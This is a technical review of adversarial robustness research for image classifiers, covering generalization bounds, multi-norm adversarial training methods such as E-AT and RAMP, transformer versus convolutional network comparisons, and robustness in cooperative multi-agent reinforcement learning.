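F is the family of models, the xᵢ are the images and the σᵢ are the coin tosses. A family that fits random labels well can memorize its training data, so its performance on that data doesn't reliably predict its performance on new images. Low complexity guarantees that the models perform similarly on training images and on new images from the same source.

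Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out what an l-infinity attack adds to this complexity for a linear classifier. If the classifier takes d input values and its weights have an lp norm of at most Θ, the attack adds at most

$$\epsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where ε is the attacker's budget. The norm p applies to the weights here, while the attack is always l-infinity. Yin and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on d.

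A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072. The factor is 3,072 to the power ½, or about 55, if the limit is on the l2 norm of the weights, but only 1 if it is on the l1 norm, because the exponent is then zero.

An l-infinity attacker can lower a linear classifier's score by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For 3,072 weights with an l2 norm of 1, that sum is about 55 when all the weights are equal in size and 1 when only one is nonzero. Limiting the l1 norm caps this sum directly and, in practice, also makes the weights sparse by driving many of them to zero.

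Liu and colleagues extended the result to a simplified transformer with one attention layer and one further layer. Attention weights change with the image, which makes such a proof difficult, so they approximated attention as a fixed linear map. This gives the transformer the same form as a two-layer network for which Yin and colleagues had already proved a bound, and the new theorem is nearly a restatement of theirs. The theorem supports the idea that a small l1 norm helps, but it gives no reason to prefer attention, because convolution actually is a linear map and so the theorem suits a small convolutional network at least as well.

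The theorem also uses a surrogate loss, which is easy to compute and never lower than the true loss under attack. A surrogate loss can bound test error, but *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that it cannot bound the gap between training and test robustness.

A more serious problem is that the theory and the experiments deal with different kinds of generalization. The theory concerns the gap between training images and new images under the same l-infinity attack. This gap was small in the group's networks. Liu and colleagues report that WideResNet's accuracy under PGD was 57.95% on training images and 55.19% on test images. Its accuracy fell to 22.55% only when the attack changed to l2, and the theorem does not cover a change of attack.

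Nor does the linear theory predict a benefit in the norms where transformers did better. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to attacks in any lr norm, where the factor becomes the larger of 1 and

$$d^{\,1-1/r-1/p}$$

With an l2 limit on the weights, this is still about 55 for l-infinity attacks but 1 for l2 and l1 attacks. Switching to an l1 limit therefore removes a penalty that applies only to l-infinity attacks, and the convolutional networks were already ahead against those attacks on CIFAR-10.

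The sparsity ratio also differs from the quantity in the theory, which is the l1 norm of the weights. Multiplying every weight in a network by ten would increase its l1 norm tenfold but leave its sparsity ratio unchanged.

The case for sparsity thus depends mainly on correlation. Across the 19 networks with a reported ratio, the correlation between sparsity and worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 0.61. This is substantial for such a varied group, but BoTNet has the highest ratio and ranks only thirteenth, behind VGG, which has one of the lowest. MLP-Mixer and PoolFormer, with ratios of 0.22 and 0.29, beat all six convolutional networks without any attention. The architectures also differ in many other ways, any of which could affect both sparsity and robustness.

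### The group's tests of the explanation

To test directly whether sparser weights improve robustness, Liu and colleagues trained ResNet with l1 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many of them toward zero. Worst-case accuracy rose by about two points, compared with a 19-point gap between ResNet and PVTv2. Stronger penalties reduced clean accuracy, and the result was very sensitive to the penalty's strength.

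They also made two of the best networks less sparse by turning off weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every training step. PVTv2's worst-case accuracy fell from 33.54% to 33.01%, and CoAtNet's from 32.17% to 30.18%. Both drops are in the predicted direction but small, and weight decay affects more than sparsity.

CoAtNet made it possible to test the effect of attention because each of the last three of its four stages can use either attention or convolution. Worst-case accuracy was 27.64% with no attention. It fell slightly to 26.69% with attention in the second stage alone, then rose to 29.96% with attention in the second and third stages and 30.30% with attention in all three. Most of the gain came with adding attention to the third stage.

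The version of CoAtNet without attention scored 27.64%, less than three points below the version with the most attention and more than 13 points above ResNet. Most of CoAtNet's lead over ResNet must therefore come from other parts of its design or training.

On the full ImageNet, Liu and colleagues compared only ViT and ResNet-101, trained with half the l-infinity budget. Worst-case accuracy was 24.77% for ViT and 20.08% for ResNet-101, a much smaller gap than the 15 points between ViT and ResNet on CIFAR-10. Their sparsity ratios were also closer, at 0.95 for ViT and 0.92 for ResNet-101. This fits the group's suggestion that more varied training data makes networks sparser. Since a convolutional network reached 0.92, attention is clearly not necessary for sparsity. ViT also did better on the trained attack this time, by 33.61% to 31.09%, so it seems to have a modest advantage in general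 robustness on ImageNet, and there was no sign that ResNet-101 had overfitted the l-infinity attack.

### How closely each network fits the trained attack

Patch size may be another explanation for the CIFAR-10 ranking. When Liu and colleagues reduced PVTv2's patches from 4 pixels on a side to 1, its clean accuracy rose from 75.99% to 87.50% and its accuracy under l-infinity PGD rose from 46.48% to 54.59%. But its l1 accuracy fell from 46.14% to 24.76%, and its worst-case accuracy fell from 33.54% to 21.10%.

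These figures are almost the same as WideResNet's. PVTv2 kept its attention layers throughout, but it lost most of its advantage on untrained attacks once it fitted the clean images and the trained attack as well as a convolutional network did. ViT's worst-case accuracy also fell, from 30.72% with 8-pixel patches to 23.78% with 2-pixel patches.

Liu and colleagues suggest that small patches make a transformer focus on local detail, as a convolutional network does, and that this focus makes it easier to fit the texture of l-infinity perturbations. If so, the ranking partly reflects how closely each network fits the attack used in training, and some transformers may generalize better because they have learned that attack less thoroughly. Training settings could contribute to this, since the group used a learning rate of 0.001 for all convolutional networks and a quarter of that for some transformers.

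The evidence for a trade-off between accuracy on the trained attack and worst-case accuracy is mixed across architectures. Over all 20 networks, accuracy under l-infinity PGD has almost no correlation with worst-case accuracy (about −0.14). The correlation is about −0.68 without CvT and CeiT, which did badly on every attack, but excluding the two worst exceptions naturally makes the pattern look stronger. VGG and ResNeXt are harder to reconcile with a trade-off, because they had nearly equal accuracy under l-infinity PGD but VGG's worst-case accuracy was twice as high. TRADES also raised ResNet's accuracy both on the trained attack and in the worst case, so improving one doesn't have to reduce the other.

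A fairer comparison would stop ResNet's training when its l-infinity accuracy reached PVTv2's 46.5%, then test both networks against l1 and l2 attacks. Closeness of fit would be the better explanation if most of the gap vanished, while the architecture would explain more of the gap if it remained.

### Common corruptions

The networks ranked very differently on ordinary image damage. Liu and colleagues tested the same adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as fog and random noise, to the CIFAR-10 test images. The six convolutional networks scored highest. WideResNet scored 81.48 and ResNet 79.24, while CoAtNet scored 70.27 and PVTv2 69.12.

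This ranking closely follows clean accuracy, so much of the convolutional networks' lead probably comes from classifying CIFAR-10 better even without disturbances. On the ImageNette version of the test, DenseNet came first, but CoAtNet and PVTv2 finished well ahead of ResNet. The best choice of network depends a good deal on the kind of disturbance expected. On CIFAR-10, PVTv2 was the best of the 20 against a mixture of attacks but one of the weaker choices for damaged images.

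## Later evidence on both questions, 2022 to 2026

Other researchers have since studied two questions from the group's two main works. The first is whether one network can resist l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together, as GBN tries to do. The second is whether robustness carries over to attacks not used in training better in transformers than in convolutional networks.

The first problem persists in networks trained against only one norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. Their accuracy averaged 23.5 points lower in the worst case over several norms than under l-infinity attacks alone.

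### Fine-tuning for all three norms

AVG, MAX and MSD run attacks in every norm throughout training. Croce and Hein greatly reduced this computation in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) by briefly fine-tuning networks that already resisted attacks in one norm. Their method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), picks either an l1 or an l-infinity attack at random at each step, so it takes about as much computation as training against a single norm. Three passes through the training data were enough on CIFAR-10, and one on ImageNet.

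E-AT can leave out l2 attacks because of how the three budgets fit together. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 in l1 and 8/255 (about 0.031) in l-infinity, every change with an l2 norm of up to

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}=\sqrt{12\times 0.0314}\approx 0.61$$

is a weighted average of an allowed l1 change and an allowed l-infinity change. The usual l2 budget of 0.5 is below this limit. A linear classifier that resists both extreme attacks must therefore resist the l2 attack too. A deep network has no such guarantee, but in practice E-AT networks resist l2 attacks well at this budget.

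The shortcut fails when the l2 budget is much larger. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) raised the budget to 1.5, and an E-AT network classified only 25.5% of images correctly under l2 attacks, compared with 52.9% under l1 attacks. A network trained with MAX, which also trains on l2 attacks, classified 35.7% correctly under l2 attacks.

The next table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with perturbation budgets of 12 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l-infinity. The first five networks were trained from scratch. The last two are fine-tuned versions of a much larger network that had already been trained with extra data against l-infinity attacks.

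| Method | Network | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | ResNet-18 | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| E-AT | ResNet-18 | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| MSD | ResNet-18 | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| MAX | ResNet-18 | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| RAMP | ResNet-18 | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |
| E-AT | WideResNet-70-16 | 89.6 | 54.4 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 51.6 |
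| RAMP | WideResNet-70-16 | 90.6 | 54.7 | 74.6 | 57.9 | 53.3 |

Maini and colleagues measured a 12-point lead for MSD over MAX, but it disappeared when Croce and Hein trained and tested both methods themselves. RAMP leads MAX by only 0.6 points, no more than the variation between training runs. The larger network and the extra data made far more difference than the choice of method, since E-AT also gained about nine points from them.

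### How RAMP works

RAMP has the highest worst-case accuracy in the table. Jiang and Singh designed it after noticing that a network robust to l-infinity attacks lost much of that robustness after a single pass of training on l1 attacks. RAMP therefore concentrates on the two norms that conflict most, which at these budgets are l1 and l-infinity. For each batch of images, fine-tuning works like this:

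1. Attack every image once in l-infinity and once in l1.
2. Find the images that the network still classifies correctly after the l-infinity attack.
3. For these images, penalize any difference between the network's predictions for the two attacked versions.
4. Add the ordinary loss on whichever version of each image has the higher loss, as MAX does.

The total loss is

$$L=L_{\max}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j}p_{\infty,j}(x_i)\,\log\frac{p_{\infty,j}(x_i)}{p_{1,j}(x_i)}$$

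where L_max is the loss from step 4, n is the number of images from step 2, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The terms p∞,j and p1,j are the probabilities that the network gives to class j after the l-infinity and l1 attacks.

Suppose there are only two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 after the l-infinity attack but 0.4 after the l1 attack. The penalty for this image is about 0.33. If the second probability rises to 0.7, the penalty falls to about 0.03. Without step 2, the penalty could pull the l1 prediction toward a wrong answer.

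When training from scratch, RAMP also uses ordinary training to limit the loss of accuracy on clean images. In each pass through the data, one copy of the network trains on clean images and another on attacked ones. RAMP then compares the two copies' weight changes in each layer. If the changes point in broadly the same direction, it mixes part of the clean change into the adversarial one. Otherwise, it discards the clean change.

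On ImageNet, RAMP raised the worst-case accuracy of XCiT-S, a small transformer, from E-AT's 23.4% to 29.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.0%. The perturbation budgets were 255 in l1, 2 in l2 and 4/255 in l-infinity. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in networks that learn to resist new attacks one after another, where an added penalty often improved accuracy against all the attacks together but lowered clean accuracy.

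### Where GBN stands

In the RAMP paper, Jiang and Singh cite GBN among several alternatives to ordinary adversarial training but leave it out of their comparison tables. They object that preprocessing and ensemble methods depend heavily on correctly recognizing the type of attack, and GBN's gates have the same weakness.

GBN's reported worst-case accuracy of 48.7% is not comparable with the figures in the table because the network and the attacks differ, although the budgets are nearly the same. If the figure were accurate, GBN would beat every ResNet-18 in the table with a much smaller network. That is possible, but the signs of gradient masking make it more likely that the attacks on GBN were too weak.

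Some newer results are also hard to compare. *Generalist++* (2025) defines "union robustness" as the average of accuracy under l-infinity and l2 attacks. By that definition, the ResNet-18 trained with RAMP would score 55.9% instead of 44.6%.

In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) added to RAMP a penalty that reduces correlations between a network's weights. The penalty raised ResNet-18's worst-case accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% with a smaller l-infinity budget of 2/255, and from 37.1% to 37.5% with the larger l2 budget of 1.5. They did not test it at the usual budgets.

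In separate tests against l-infinity attacks alone, the penalty had a clearer effect on the gap in accuracy between training images and new ones. At the strength that Jin and colleagues used with RAMP, this gap shrank from 9.6 to 5.1 points under PGD. But accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly, from 47.1% to 46.5%, so the smaller gap did not make the network more robust.

### Separate experts for separate norms

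Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, returned to GBN's idea of giving each type of perturbation its own part of the network. They used a mixture of experts, in which some layers have several versions, called experts, and a router sends each input to one of them. The experts have different weights, whereas GBN's branches differ only in how they normalize their inputs.

Training a separate network for every norm would be expensive, so Zhang and Wang train only two, one against l1 attacks and one against l-infinity attacks. They then connect the two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, by a curve:

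$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\omega+t^2\,\theta_2$$

Each value of t between 0 and 1 gives a complete network. Only the third set of weights, ω, which bends the curve, changes at this stage. Zhang and Wang use MSD to train ω at random points along the curve against attacks in all three norms. On CIFAR-100, the networks near each end were most resistant to attacks in that end's norm, while resistance to l2 attacks peaked in between.

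They choose the experts from networks along this curve. Only the layers that matter most for robustness get separate experts, and the rest of the network is shared. On CIFAR-100, the worst-case accuracy was 2.37 points higher than with the best earlier method they tested, and on ImageNet-100 it was 2.13 points higher. They did not test on CIFAR-10, so these results do not show whether the method beats RAMP there.

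Zhang and Wang recognized that an attacker might make the router choose an expert that is weak against the attack. They therefore exclude any expert with poor worst-case robustness, which limits the damage from a wrong choice. GBN has no such safeguard. The new design still needs careful testing because the router switches abruptly between experts, which could mask gradients, as GBN's gates might.

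### Attacks outside the three norms

Real attackers are not limited to changes bounded by lp norms. *MultiRobustBench* tests 16 defenses on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack, including color changes and small shifts of pixels, at 20 strengths each. It scores each defense by comparing its accuracy with that of a ResNet-18 trained directly against the same attack, which would score 100.

The best average score was 67.8, but the best worst-case score was 3.3. In the worst case, all 16 defenses did worse than random guessing. Attacks that move or stretch parts of the image were the hardest to resist. A network trained only against l2 attacks, with a million extra synthetic images, came second on average, ahead of several trained against all three norms.

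Training against several norms helps somewhat with unfamiliar attacks. Jiang and Singh tested networks against six attacks that none of the networks had trained on, including artificial fog and snow. RAMP's worst-case accuracy was 26.1%, compared with 24.4% for MAX and 19.1% for training against l-infinity alone.

### Transformers and convolutional networks on ImageNet

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, compared the transformer ViT with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Like the Beihang group, they trained only against l-infinity attacks and tested in all three norms. They used AutoAttack for every test, with budgets of 4/255 in l-infinity, 2 in l2 and 75 in l1.

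They also varied the training and the first layers. ConvNeXt normally begins by cutting the image into patches, as ViT does, but its patches are smaller. A convolutional stem replaces this step with several layers of small, overlapping filters. The full recipe includes pretraining on clean images, strong image alterations and longer training. The table gives robust accuracies in percent.

| Network | Training and first layers | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
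|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Basic | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 |
| ViT-S | Basic | 31.8 | 35.5 | 15.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Basic, with pretraining | 41.6 | 42.4 | 18.9 |
| ViT-S | Basic, with pretraining | 39.1 | 34.5 | 12.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Full recipe and stem | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| ViT-S | Full recipe and stem | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Full recipe and stem | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| ViT-B | Full recipe and stem | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |

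With basic training, the convolutional network did better against the trained attack and the transformer did better against the two untrained attacks, which matches the group's result. Pretraining on clean images reversed the order on the untrained attacks. With the full recipe and the stem, the transformer led on them again, by about two points at the small size and seven to nine at the large size. The large ViT is the best evidence here for the group's view because it lost only 1.5 points against the trained attack.

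The stem alone sometimes mattered more than the choice between the two families. With basic training, it raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under l2 attacks from 28.9% to 40.2% but barely changed its accuracy under l-infinity attacks. This result is hard to reconcile with the group's suggestion that focusing on local detail makes networks overfit the attack used in training, since the stem's small filters also respond to local detail.

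Weight sparsity is not an obvious explanation either. The stem adds only about 0.1% to ConvNeXt-T's parameters, so it could noticeably raise the network's sparsity only by changing how the other layers learn. Comparing the sparsity of networks with and without the stem would help test the group's theory.

### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites the group's study and reports a much larger comparison, which produced a different ranking. Researchers from Université Laval, Mila and other institutions took 40 pretrained networks with 19 architectures and fine-tuned each against l-infinity attacks on six small datasets, including photographs of flowers, cars and aircraft. They used two training losses and three fine-tuning procedures, for 1,440 combinations in all, and tuned the settings for each separately.

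They then measured accuracy on clean images, on images with common damage such as blur, and under AutoAttack in the three norms, using the same budgets as Singh and colleagues. To rank the networks overall, they ranked them on each pair of dataset and test condition and counted each ranking as one ballot.

ConvNeXt-base, pretrained on a large labeled set of images, came first with an average accuracy of 66% over all datasets and conditions. The hybrid CoAtNet-2 came second with 62%. A convolutional network also came first on each of the six datasets.

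This contradicts the group's results less than it seems to. Only two of the five test conditions are attacks in untrained norms. The other three are clean images, common corruptions and the trained attack, where the group also found convolutional networks ahead on CIFAR-10. Averaged over the same five conditions, the group's own CIFAR-10 scores are 54.5 for WideResNet and 54.7 for PVTv2, even though PVTv2 leads by almost 13 points in worst-case accuracy.

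Some of the findings agree with the group's. CoAtNet came second in both studies. Convolutional networks gained more than transformers from the TRADES loss, which had also narrowed the gap between ResNet and PVTv2. Scores under the five conditions were also less closely correlated among convolutional networks (0.74) than among transformers (0.82) or hybrids (0.87).

The effect of network size is less clear. Larger networks did better in this comparison, but in *MultiRobustBench* ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 were generally more robust to a range of attacks than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Those ResNets were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, so pretraining may explain part of the difference.

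### The group's later defenses

The Beihang group has since worked on several other kinds of defense. Its defensive patches (2022) are printed patterns that help recognition models identify the objects they are stuck on, such as traffic signs. Balance adversarial training (2023) adjusts the training attacks for each class, because ordinary adversarial training leaves some classes much less robust than others. A 2025 method makes language models produce less toxic text by adjusting their internal representations during generation.

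The group also studied teams of AI agents that learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as the reward a team can expect while a disturbance continues, and resilience as the reward it can expect after the disturbance ends, starting from the state the disturbance left it in. A power grid, for example, needs robustness to keep working during a fault and resilience to recover from a blackout.

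The study covers 18 tasks in four simulated settings: robotic hands, groups of drones, traffic control and voltage control in power grids. Li and colleagues trained teams of agents with three common algorithms and varied 15 training settings one at a time. They then applied 13 disturbances. Six affected the agents' observations, six affected their actions, and one changed the environment, for example by altering an object's mass. The observation and action disturbances came in a weak form applied to all agents and a stronger form applied to a single agent.

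They report 82,620 experiments in total, which took about 230,000 GPU hours. Most of these experiments are repeated tests of the same trained teams, since each team went through 27 tests.

Training settings made a large difference. A higher learning rate for the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, usually helped, while sharing one set of weights among all agents often hurt. The best settings for each task raised robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues chose the settings by their scores on the same measures. The settings also raised the robustness of ERNIE, a separate method for training robust teams, by 66%, which is more convincing evidence, although the tasks were the same.

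Li and colleagues also asked whether teams that resist one disturbance resist others. Robustness to disturbances of observations, actions and the environment was much less correlated across these three kinds than within each. The correlation was also weaker between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents. Li and colleagues call these kinds of robustness "uncorrelated", but their tests show only that the correlations are weaker.

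The group's image studies trained networks against one attack and then tested them on others. The teams here trained without disturbances, so the correlations show only whether teams that resist one disturbance also resist another, not whether training against one would protect against others. On that question, Li and colleagues cite earlier work on M3DDPG, a method that trains agents to withstand small disturbances to the whole team. Those agents failed when a large disturbance hit just one of them.
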